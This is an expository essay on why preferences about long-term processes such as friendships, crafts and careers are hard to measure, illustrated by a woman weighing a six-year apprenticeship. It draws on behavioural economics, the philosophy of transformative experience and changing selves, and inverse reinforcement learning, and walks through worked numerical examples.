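# Measuring Preferences About Friendships, Skills and Careers That Take Years to Judge

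## Why preferences about friendships, skills and careers are hard to measure

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Economists, psychologists and builders of AI systems usually try to measure preferences by watching what people choose or by asking them, and most of these measurements take minutes or hours. This works tolerably well for preferences about ice cream, but much less well for preferences about long-term processes such as friendships, crafts and careers, which unfold over years and which people value partly for how they unfold.

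Consider Maya, who is twenty-six and lives a few streets from friends she has known since school. A workshop in a distant city has offered her a six-year apprenticeship as an instrument maker. A researcher, or an AI system meant to advise her, has two hours with her before she decides whether to stay near her friends or go.

In a two-hour session, Maya can say which way she leans and how strongly, and compare forty pairs of short descriptions of workshop life and life at home. She can pick up a gouge and find that she likes the smell of spruce. A few choices between money now and more money later will give a rough measure of her patience. But at forty hours a week and forty-eight weeks a year, the apprenticeship takes about 11,500 hours. She cannot learn in one session what the work is like after 6,000 hours, how her old friendships would fare at a distance, or whether at forty she would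 be glad she went.

### What counts as a preference

Evidence of a preference can come from what a person does (a revealed preference), what they say they would do (a stated preference) or how they judge the choice afterwards. Approving of the choice afterwards is called reflective endorsement. The three kinds of evidence can disagree. For example, Maya might stay, tell everyone she would rather have gone, and at fifty be glad she stayed.

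Owain Evans's MIT doctoral thesis on learning people's preferences from their choices, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), discusses two further distinctions. One is between actual and informed preferences. A person's actual preference is how they rank the options now, given their current beliefs. Their informed preference is how they would rank the options if they knew the relevant facts, which for a long-term process include what it is like to live with. Suppose Maya pictures herself carving scrolls, but the workshop's apprentices spend their first two years sharpening tools and mending school cellos. Her actual preference may be to go and her informed preference to stay.

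Evans's other distinction is between basic preferences, for things a person wants for their own sake, and derived preferences, for things they want as a means to something else. Maya may want the craft itself, or she may want steady work with her hands and have been offered no such work except instrument making. Her choice looks the same either way, but her reason would greatly affect how she responded to a job offer from a local furniture maker. Evans also models how outcomes combine, using the idea from microeconomics that some goods replace each other while others are worth more together. Six years at a bench, for example, may be a fine life with friends nearby and a poor one without them, in which case adding separate scores for "craft" and "friends" will give a misleading total.

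In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two coincide when a child picks chocolate over vanilla. But if a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice may mostly reflect a misjudgment of the risk. They list five conditions under which revealed and normative preferences are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choice over time.

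Maya's decision meets nearly all of them. Staying is what happens if she does nothing, and defaults strongly affect what people do. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically. So if Maya stays, she may have chosen her friends over the apprenticeship, or she may just not have sent in the form. The decision is also more complex because its consequences are years away. An economist who sees a household saving little cannot easily tell whether it cares little about the future or has underestimated its future medical bills. Similarly, if Maya turns down the apprenticeship, she may be impatient, or she may be patient but too pessimistic about the market for violins.

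Choice over time makes a deeper kind of trouble, because one person can reveal two opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues show this with a standard model in which costs and rewards at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on carry the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, the number that multiplies the value of a reward for each period of delay. The other number, β, marks down everything that is not happening right now. Let β be ½ and δ be 1, and take an investment that costs 4 units and returns 6 one period later. From a distance, both sides are marked down by half:

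−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

The investment looks worth making. On the day itself the cost counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

Maya might sign up in January for a September start and then stay at home on the morning of the move. Both are real choices, and it isn't obvious which one should count as her preference.

Even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent, a researcher has to decide how much her future satisfaction should count. Beshears and colleagues put the discount rate implied by American households' savings at around 5% a year. That is far higher than the risk of dying would justify, and they consider that risk the only reason for discounting that is easy to defend. At 5%, satisfaction twenty years away counts for a little over a third as much as the same satisfaction today. A researcher who takes Maya's measured impatience at face value is therefore deciding that her life at forty-six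 matters much less than her life now.

### How AI systems learn preferences

In reward learning, an AI system uses human behaviour or feedback to infer what it should aim for. Two reward learning methods come up often.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards, taking a record of what somebody did and searching for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver takes the coast road every morning although the motorway is quicker, the algorithm may infer that she values the view. But this inference usually assumes that people plan and act optimally, and the driver may never have heard of the motorway. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), which summarises Evans's later project,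 explains that people typically fall short of this assumption: they plan routes less well than Google Maps does, and they procrastinate. Evans's group built algorithms that allow for such failings and compared their inferences with those of several hundred people, treating human judgement as the standard for simple, everyday situations. It is much less clear whose judgement could serve as the standard for something like a six-year apprenticeship.

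In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and mark the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such marks to predict which outputs people will favour. Developers then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method's great attraction is that nobody has to write down what a good answer is, which would be impossible for most questions.

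*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a small experiment in which people compared segments of a vehicle's route through a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each person judged 40 to 50 pairs, and the final dataset held 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers first taught each participant how the game worked and what earned or lost points. Afterwards they discarded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, reasoning that the person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. Both steps are reasonable in a game, but researchers couldn't take either with Maya. They can't teach her beforehand how many points a year in the workshop is worth to her, and no answer she gives is so plainly wrong that they could throw it out.

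### Four separate problems

Four problems separate Maya's two hours from her six years, and solving one can leave the others unsolved. First, she has had too little experience of her options. Second, no experimenter can give her those options. Third, the feedback comes years late, and fourth, she will change in the meantime.

**Too little exposure.** *How to make friends?* (University of Kansas, 2018) describes two studies by Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the university, of how much time a friendship takes. In the first, 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months each reported how many hours they had spent with someone they had met since, and how close the two had become. In the second, Hall asked 112 first-year students about two new acquaintances soon after term began, and again four and seven weeks later. He combined the results and estimated that a casual friendship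 takes roughly 40 to 60 hours, a friendship 80 to 100, and a good friendship more than 200. Hours spent working together counted for less.

These figures are rougher than they look. *How many hours does it take to make a friend?*, from Simply Psychology, lists separate figures for the two samples, and they differ widely.

| Stage | Adults who had moved | First-year students | Hall's combined estimate |
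|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 94 hours | 43 hours | 40–60 hours |
| Friend | 164 hours | 57 hours | 80–100 hours |
| Good or best friend | 219 hours | 119 hours | over 200 hours |

The combined estimate for a casual friend is close to the students' figure, and the estimate for a good friend is close to the adults'. The adults also relied on memory, and probably included hours spent together after the friendship had already deepened. Both studies covered only relationships that lasted. Florida Tech's *Time & Close Friendship* reports that pairs who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks. But people also spend less time with people they like less, so the hours do not simply cause the friendship.

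Only the order of magnitude matters for Maya. Two hours is one per cent of 200. According to Simply Psychology, the average person socialises for 41 minutes a day. If Maya did the same and spent all of that time with one new acquaintance in the new city, she would need nearly ten months to reach 200 hours. Even then, Hall's scale would measure how close the two of them were, not whether the friendship had been worth having.

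When people have little experience of the options, they may work out a preference on the spot. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out that laboratory subjects often choose between unfamiliar things, and argue that constructing a preference is not irrational as long as the person does it in a reasonable way. Their argument supports the view that Maya is being sensible, but it gives less reason to expect her answer in the session to match the one she would give after a year at the bench.

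Telling Maya what she is missing may not be enough. Beshears and colleagues use "informed preference" in a practical sense, to mean the choices of people with training or education in the matter, and they warn that a small amount of either does little. A two-page survey explaining an employer's matching contribution failed to get non-participants to enrol, even where turning down the match lost them money and gained them nothing. Some of what Maya lacks may also be impossible to tell her, if the apprenticeship is what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that a person can understand only by going through it.

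**Options no experimenter can hand out.** Economists have traditionally distrusted self-reports because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Laboratory experiments usually address this by giving subjects what they choose, so a subject who picks a mug takes it home. An experimenter can't give someone a friendship, because the other person has to want it too. A funder could buy Maya the apprenticeship, but couldn't also give her the six years at home to compare it with. Most questions about such options therefore stay hypothetical.

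Relying on self-reports is less of a problem than economists once thought. Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports should carry some weight, partly because researchers can collect them when people have no choice to make. A researcher can ask a diner hours ahead how many courses she means to eat, while her behaviour shows only what she does at the table. Maya will decide once, but a researcher could ask her about her decision every month for a year. Beshears and colleagues also give a reason for caution. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

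**Feedback that arrives years late.** People learn what suits them largely from consequences, and they learn best when those come quickly. Beshears and colleagues cite credit-card records in which new account holders pay four times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience. Paying a fee lowers a customer's chance of paying it again the next month by a third. They conclude that experienced people's choices are better evidence of their interests than beginners' choices are. This is useful for decisions that people make often, such as how to handle a monthly bill, which a card holder receives forty-eight times in four years. But Maya gets only one apprenticeship in six years. She could ask older makers how their careers turned out, but they trained in a different market, and people respond far more to their own experience than to other people's. An AI system that learns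 from ratings has the same difficulty, because the most important rating won't exist for years.

Researchers can shorten the delay in an experiment, but people can then repeat a choice far more often than they could in life. *Armed with information people make poor choices study finds* (2010), a release from the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment in which 78 people made 250 choices between an option that paid more points at once and one that could lead to more points later. Those who received full and accurate information about what they would give up in the short term by choosing the long-term option took the quick payoff more than twice as often as those who received false information or none. The release concludes that people must choose a long-term option repeatedly before they feel its benefits. It is easy to arrange 250 repetitions on a screen, but Maya would be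 forty-four by the time she finished just three six-year apprenticeships in a row.

**The person choosing changes.** Some of the change is quick. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that each person's varied systematically over fairly short periods, so a single session with Maya may fall on a day when she is unusually patient. Other changes take decades. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift when people interact with AI, reviews evidence that adults tend to gain self-control and take a longer view as they age. Choosing can also change what a person likes, most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and Maya's is both.

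People have long disagreed about whether such shifts are real changes in taste. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems keep up with users' evolving preferences, cites the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who in 1977 modelled tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to accumulated experience with a good. On that view, Maya at thirty-two knows more about what she wanted at twenty-six, and her later verdict corrects the earlier one. But if the workshop changes her tastes themselves, her later verdict reflects different wants, and she may sincerely endorse her choice whether she went or stayed. A researcher then has to decide which Maya's ranking to measure.

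## Whether a person can have a preference about a life not yet lived

A researcher deciding whether to measure Maya's ranking at twenty-six or at forty assumes that she has one at both ages. At forty she will have views about the life she has led, but at twenty-six she may have only a guess, and some philosophers argue that she lacks good grounds even for a rough one. If they are right, her answers in a two-hour session show what she imagines the apprenticeship would be like, and may show nothing about how good it would be for her.

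### Paul's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) set off a long debate. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, works through the decision to have a child and notes that the argument also applies to choosing a career. For Maya it runs as follows:

1. Maya wants to choose by what each life would be like for her.
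2. To choose rationally on that basis, she needs at least approximate values for the outcomes.
3. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and the apprenticeship is one of these.
4. Maya therefore has no acceptable way to put a value on it.
5. The apprenticeship may also replace her core preferences, so that she would end up judging it by standards she does not yet hold.

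The values matter because of how the usual calculation works. Suppose Maya sees a 60% chance that the workshop leads to a life worth 8 to her and a 40% chance that it leads to a life worth 3. The expected value of going is then:

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6

On Paul's argument, Maya could know both percentages and still have nothing to put in place of the 8 and the 3.

The claim that some experiences can't be known in advance rests on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. L. A. Paul adds that until then Mary can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how intensely, and calls such an experience epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it deeply alters your outlook,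 for example by replacing the priorities you cared about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely personally transformative, while having a first child is usually both.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. One is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to choose steak over seafood, because she has eaten bad seafood before and knows how much she would mind it. But someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad the worst case would be, so she can't use maximin to decide whether to try it.

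Paul accepts that there is a fact about how good the apprenticeship would be for Maya, but she can't know it beforehand. If an exact physical duplicate of her did the six years first, the duplicate could tell her what value to assign. Maya might also guess the right value now, although Paul would call that luck. So a researcher may have something real to measure, even though Maya is badly placed to report it. She is also badly placed to report the value of staying, since she hasn't lived through the next six years at home either.

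### How well the argument fits Maya

Maya has more relevant experience than Mary in the black-and-white room. She has held a gouge, worked forty-hour weeks and missed people she was fond of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul that draw on such experience. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points to the predictable parts of parenthood, such as lost sleep and lost money, which many graduate students already know well. Maya could reason the same way from a summer in a joiner's shop and a winter on very little pay.

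A person may need only partial knowledge to do the calculation. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblances to familiar experiences often let a person assign probabilities to how desirable a new one would be. Maya would need only reasonable probabilities for how the workshop might turn out, including some chance that she would love it and some chance that she would be miserable, even if she didn't know that it is worth 8.

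Paul answers Harman that if earlier experience taught someone enough, the later experience was not transformative for that person. This is fair, but it makes the premise a matter of degree that varies from person to person. A month in the workshop would teach Maya what it is like to sharpen tools all day, but not what it is like to pick up a violin and hear at once what is wrong with it, which may be most of what makers love about the work.

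Friendship fits the argument less neatly, because it changes people in small steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner with them. Yet decades later, a person may look back on a relationship she could never have imagined at the start. Maya will decide whether to ring someone on Sunday, which she can easily imagine, but she will never decide whether to have a thirty-year friendship.

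The premise that the experience will change her values is harder to answer. Paul lists things a prospective parent can't foresee, such as whether she will care less about her career or love her cat just as much. Likewise, Maya can have a good idea of workshop life without knowing how much she will mind, at thirty-two, that she no longer sees her old friends.

### What other people's lives can tell her

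Former apprentices could describe the workshop to Maya. Paul, following the philosopher David Lewis, replies that no description teaches someone what a wholly new experience is like. But Maya may be able to learn how good something is without learning what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be reasonable to look. Deciding whether to do the apprenticeship is harder, because some people are glad they did one and others are not.

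Maya could then rely on statistics about how other people's lives turned out. Paul considers this approach for parenthood, dividing parents into those who are better off with children and those who are worse off, and childless people into those who would have been better or worse off with them. If far more parents were better off than worse off, and most childless people would have been better off with children, having a child would be the rational choice. Paul's first objection is that the evidence doesn't support this. By many measures, parents with children at home have lower average life satisfaction than other people, and the psychological results are mixed. The second objection is that deciding this way means ignoring your own feelings. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, and finds it bizarre that she would decide against having one only because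 of the statistics.

Sarah Moss, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia entry also discusses, points out that a statistic about a group may be wrong for a particular member. Suppose 70% of former apprentices are glad they trained, but only 40% of those who left close friends behind are. Maya would be leaving close friends, so 70% is the wrong figure for her. She may also have another trait that matters just as much but that nobody has thought to record.

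That problem affects a researcher as much as Maya, but Paul's complaint about Sally does not apply to the researcher. Paul holds that Maya's choice is authentically hers only if she assigns the values herself. A researcher who only wants to predict how Maya will judge her life at forty can use other people's reports without meeting that requirement. The prediction may be good evidence about her later ranking even if she would be right not to defer to it when choosing.

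### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. Maya would ask whether she wants to find out what life as an instrument maker is like and who she would become in it, rather than whether she will enjoy it. She can have this preference now, and a researcher could measure it in an afternoon. But the researcher still wouldn't know which life she would prefer once she had found out.

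Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls a wish for new preferences a "paradoxically promiscuous" reason. It is equally a reason to have a child and to emigrate. It would also give Maya as much reason to join a fishing fleet, which doesn't interest her, as to make violins.

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, offers a different account, which distinguishes self-cultivation from aspiration. People engaged in self-cultivation change themselves to serve values they already have, and can see in advance exactly what they stand to gain. Callard, for example, gave up vegetarianism because she cared about being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary cooked meat. Aspiration is the attempt to acquire a value that one does not yet fully hold. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she wanted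 "a fulfilling life". She began to see the worth of classics as she translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In her chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls the reason that moves such a person "proleptic", meaning that she acts on it while knowing that her grasp of the value is still defective.

Following Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that valuing something involves believing that it is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. Maya may believe that instrument making is worthwhile but have only begun to develop the rest. If a researcher asks her to rate how much she values the craft, a low score could mean that she doesn't care about it or that she has barely begun to. It would help to ask whether she wants to come to care about it, and to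 ask again after she has practised it for some months.

Critics doubt that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. Wolfson, reviewing Callard's book in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. Maya already likes the smell of spruce, which is an ordinary reason to pick up the gouge again tomorrow. Callard anticipates this point and replies that such a weak, early liking can't support six years of work as a settled value could. Callard says her own career in classics was brief, so an aspirant can proceed sensibly and still end up somewhere else.

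### Asking a better-informed Maya

If Maya's present judgement is too poor to rely on, a researcher might instead try to find out what she would prefer if she were better informed. Informed-preference theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies such preferences. In the strongest versions, an ideal adviser decides what Maya should pursue. This adviser is Maya as she would be if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, every life open to her.

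Connie Rosati made two arguments against these versions in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. First, Maya might not care what such an adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how Maya's friends feel when she criticises them. If Maya has little empathy herself, the advice may leave her as unmoved as a chocolate-hater would be by advice from a chocolate-obsessed version of herself. Second, such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing an ice cream, means choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the next that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

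David Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by considering how the adviser would get the information. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper by the writer gwern, describes three kinds of adviser. One who hasn't lived the lives lacks the experience that was supposed to matter. One who lives them one after another brings the memory of earlier lives into later ones, and so can't know what it is like to have spent forty years in one town and known nothing else. A third could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but might then judge the same life differently at different times, with no further standpoint from which to decide which judgment is right. Gwern objects that these problems matter only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People make rough comparisons every day, and a rough comparison of two lives may be good enough.

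Fumagalli (2025) takes much the same position in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Fumagalli distinguishes ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited mental powers, from informed preferences, which require accurate information and careful judgement. Fumagalli gives up the ideal version and treats Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms as aimed at it. Under the informed version, how much a person must know can vary with the choice, and her preferences may be partly inconsistent.

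To find such preferences, Fumagalli draws on an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. One option counts as clearly better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices change with irrelevant features of the situation, the researcher discards any choices based on a demonstrable mistake about the options. If the remaining choices still conflict, the researcher treats the ranking as indeterminate.

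Suppose a researcher asks Maya once a month for a year, and she leans towards going when the question mentions the craft and towards staying when it mentions her friends. By this standard the researcher should report that she has no determinate preference yet, which is a valid finding. Fumagalli's defence therefore works, but only if an informed preference need not reflect what six years at the bench are like. If it must, Rosati's and Sobel's objections apply again. Researchers can measure a preference informed only by accurate facts about pay, hours and drop-out rates, but those facts don't tell Maya what the six years would be like, which is what she most needed to know.

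### Why a life is more than its moments

A researcher could perhaps avoid judgements of whole lives by recording how well Maya is doing at each moment and adding up the results, but J. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the total could be wrong even if every entry were right. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins blissfully and ends in misery. Suppose Maya's six years at the workshop score 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and six years at home would score 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Both add up to 33, but Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. Psychologists have since tested this by asking people to rate whole lives.

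Timing alone doesn't explain the difference. Velleman suspects that a politician would be more or less indifferent between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. But he would care a great deal if he learned that the early success came just before a collapse, or that the late success was the culmination of a long struggle. Velleman explains this by arguing that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He imagines ten bad years of marriage, followed either by a happy second marriage or by happiness in the same marriage. Day by day the two lives may be equally good, but only in the second do the bad years contribute to the later happiness instead of being wasted.

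On this view, nobody could fully score Maya's first year of sharpening tools when it ended, because its contribution to her life would depend on whether she became a maker and whether she came to see that year as the start of something. Velleman claims only that such judgements are reasonable, but that is enough for his case against simple addition, which would rule them out from the start. *A new well-being atomism* instead defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments, using a broader account of what can make a moment good. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), an essay on how the shape of a life affects its value, concedes that the claim most in need of support is that a change in meaning brings a change in welfare.

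### Two paths, each with an approving later self

If moments don't add up to a life, the obvious alternative is to wait and ask Maya at forty about the whole of it. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who must choose between a post at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid. For Maya, with invented scores out of 10, it might look like this:

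| Who is judging | Life as an instrument maker | Life near her friends |
|---|---|---|
| Maya at forty, having gone | 9 | 5 |
| Maya at forty, having stayed | 3 | 8 |

Whether Maya goes to the workshop or stays, she will later endorse her choice on reflection and would turn down the other path, so her endorsement can't show which path is better. She will live only one of these lives, and a researcher who interviews her afterwards will hear that she chose well whichever it was. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a practical version of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. A careers adviser could pass this test by nudging Maya towards either choice, because at forty she would judge herself better off for having made it.

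More information may not make the two Mayas agree. Bykvist points out that someone with an ideal, such as honesty, wants to live up to it even in a future in which she has stopped caring about it. If Maya thinks that people should stay close to their old friends, learning that the workshop would change her mind may strike her as a reason not to go. But if she wants to live near her friends only for as long as she goes on wanting it, the same information might settle the question.

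A researcher needs a rule for combining the scores into a ranking, and different rules can give different rankings. Averaging each column gives 6 for going to make instruments and 6.5 for staying, so staying wins. Bykvist rejects this rule because it lowers the score of a life that Maya would love based on the opinion of a Maya who never led it. He would compare only the score each woman gives her own life, which is 9 against 8, so going wins. But that comparison assumes that both women use the scale in the same way. If the instrument maker has become a harsher judge and takes two points off everything, her scores become 7 and 3. Staying then wins by 8 to 7, even though she is just as glad that she went.

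Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops a rule that also counts what the present Maya values. In a Cardiff University blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes a person's past, present and future selves as a group on whose behalf she decides. She values each outcome by a weighted combination of how those selves value it, then accounts for how likely the outcome is. Past selves may count if they made sacrifices to put her where she is, as Maya's did if she worked evenings at nineteen to pay for a woodwork course.

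Leave the past selves aside, and suppose that Maya at twenty-six gives 4 to going and 6 to staying. Let *w* be the weight of her present view, and let the rest go to the later self on each path:

Going: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

Staying: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

If Maya's present and later views get equal weight, staying scores higher, at 7 to 6.5. If her present view gets only a quarter of the weight, going scores higher, at 7.75 to 7.5. The two options tie when *w*, the weight on her present view, is one third. Pettigrew allows people to favour their present selves somewhat, but a researcher cannot tell from Maya's choices or her later approval whether her present view should get more or less than a third of the weight.

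Paul has raised two objections to this approach, both reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. The first is that the formula treats Maya's future selves like other people whose interests she must balance, when her difficulty was how to see one of them as herself. The second is that it requires a common scale for the scores of different selves. Pettigrew tries to construct one by matching intervals on one self's scale to intervals on another's, but whether any such method succeeds is still an open question.

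## Inferring long-term preferences from records of behaviour

Suppose Maya takes the apprenticeship, and over six years a researcher collects records of her train journeys home, her calls to old friends and her late evenings at the bench. The researcher can then study the life Maya is living instead of asking her to imagine one. But several quite different preference rankings can usually explain the same records, and they are harder to tell apart the longer a person has to wait for what she wants.

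### How the inference works

Bayesian IRL starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It then revises the probabilities according to how well each candidate explains what the person did. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans set out the rule in an essay on how IRL can go wrong:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is its probability before anyone looks at the record. Each other factor is the probability that someone with that reward function would take action a in situation s. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The algorithm calculates the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

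Suppose the algorithm has only two candidates for Maya, and starts by treating them as equally likely. In one, she cares so much about her old friends that she would spend 80% of her free weekends with them. In the other, she cares less and would spend 40%. She then goes home on three free weekends out of four:

Cares a great deal: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.102

Cares less: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.038

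The probability that she cares a great deal rises from 50% to 73%.

The inference depends mostly on the 80% and the 40%, which come from a behavioural model rather than from the record. A behavioural model is an assumption about how people with given preferences act. Some models assume that people always choose the best action. The Boltzmann-rational model, which is also common, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the person and α measures how reliably they pick the better option. If going home is worth 2 points more to Maya than staying in, she goes home 88% of the time when α is 1, and half the time when α is 0.

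A model is misspecified when its assumptions about how people act are wrong, as when the driver on the coast road has never heard of the motorway. Steinhardt and Evans think long-term plans create two further problems, one with the data and one with the model.

### Snapshots of many people or years of one

Long-term plans are easier to recognise as they unfold in panel data, which are repeated observations of the same people. But most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many different people, because internet services log individual sessions and hardly anyone tracks one person for years.

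A series of snapshots can show a total changing without showing who changed. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a candidate whose support rises by two percentage points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters came over to her, or perhaps 6% came over and 4% left. Similarly, if a survey finds that 30% of the people in violin workshops spend their days sharpening tools, they may all be beginners on their way to making violins, or some of them may have settled into sharpening for good. The beginners and those who settled probably have different preferences, but a survey taken on a single day would not distinguish them.

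Some companies hold years of data on the same person, but mainly about what she does online, so they have the least data on how her long-term plans turn out. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia most days. Her log would probably include the reading, but is less likely to include the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result. Maya's log might likewise contain hundreds of searches for varnish recipes and nothing about the first time a cellist tried an instrument she had made.

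### Ninety-nine dull days

The difficulty with the model would remain even if the record were complete. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve an important goal on day 100. Let each dull day cost her 1 point, let the goal be worth G, and let δ be her daily discount factor. Starting makes sense on day 1 only if:

δ⁹⁹ × G > 1 + δ + δ² + … + δ⁹⁸

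Without discounting, G must be more than 99. If δ is 0.99, the costs add up to about 63 points and the goal keeps only 37% of its value, so G must be more than about 170. The threshold climbs quickly as δ falls:

| Daily discount factor | The goal must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 170 |
| 0.98 | 319 |
| 0.95 | 3,189 |

Even an algorithm that correctly infers a person's plan can infer only a minimum value for the goal, because a person whose goal was worth a million points would have left the same record. That minimum also depends on a discount factor that nobody has observed.

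An algorithm may also fail to detect the plan. If it models her as simply enjoying dull work, it will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An algorithm that models her goal can get all 100 right, but it has to predict a long chain of actions, and small errors along the way can make it less accurate than the first algorithm.

Small errors in predicting the dull days can outweigh a correct prediction of day 100. Suppose the "enjoys dull work" model gives a 99% probability to work on every day, and so only 1% to what happens on day 100. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the goal model gives a 100% probability to what happens on day 100 but allows for an occasional day off before then. If it gives work a probability below 94.5% on each dull day, it fits the whole record worse than the model that has her preferences backwards.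 Bayesian IRL would then favour the wrong model, unless the goal had started with a sufficiently higher probability.

The error matters once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the wrong model would predict that she would ignore it and carry on with the dull work. Likewise, an assistant that had watched Maya's first two years might conclude that she loved sharpening and find her more of it, when she wanted to be allowed to carve.

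Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail than this. Someone studying for an exam, for example, goes over past papers and skips the chapters that won't come up, which someone who just liked reading wouldn't do. A model that correctly represented the goal could predict such details, and so predict better than one that didn't. They call the objection reasonable, but answer that better understanding has not always led to better prediction. Sentences have a tree-like grammatical structure, yet for years the models that best predicted the next word mostly made no use of it and relied only on the few words before. The neural networks that replaced them predict text far better, also without built-in grammatical trees. More detail would probably help an algorithm predict what Maya does, but it could predict her behaviour well without correctly identifying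 what she is working towards.

They suggest picking out the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right. In the example of the 99 dull days, that means predicting day 100 correctly. For Maya, it might mean the week when the workshop offers her a permanent job. But somebody has to know which week matters before the algorithm can give it extra weight.

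Even a model that predicts someone's behaviour perfectly might be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, because he denies the risk or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour well in many different situations. People who know something about addiction doubt that he values it, but they rely on knowledge that is missing from any record of Bob's behaviour, however long.

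### Putting things off

People often procrastinate on things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans model a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits. Finishing earns her a reward R a little later, and R shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this woman waits until the last possible day.

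Steinhardt and Evans gave her choices to two algorithms. One assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it calculated a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort of a day's work. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, so after nine days of data its estimate of R was roughly back where it had started. The other algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never calculated a high probability that she didn't care about finishing.

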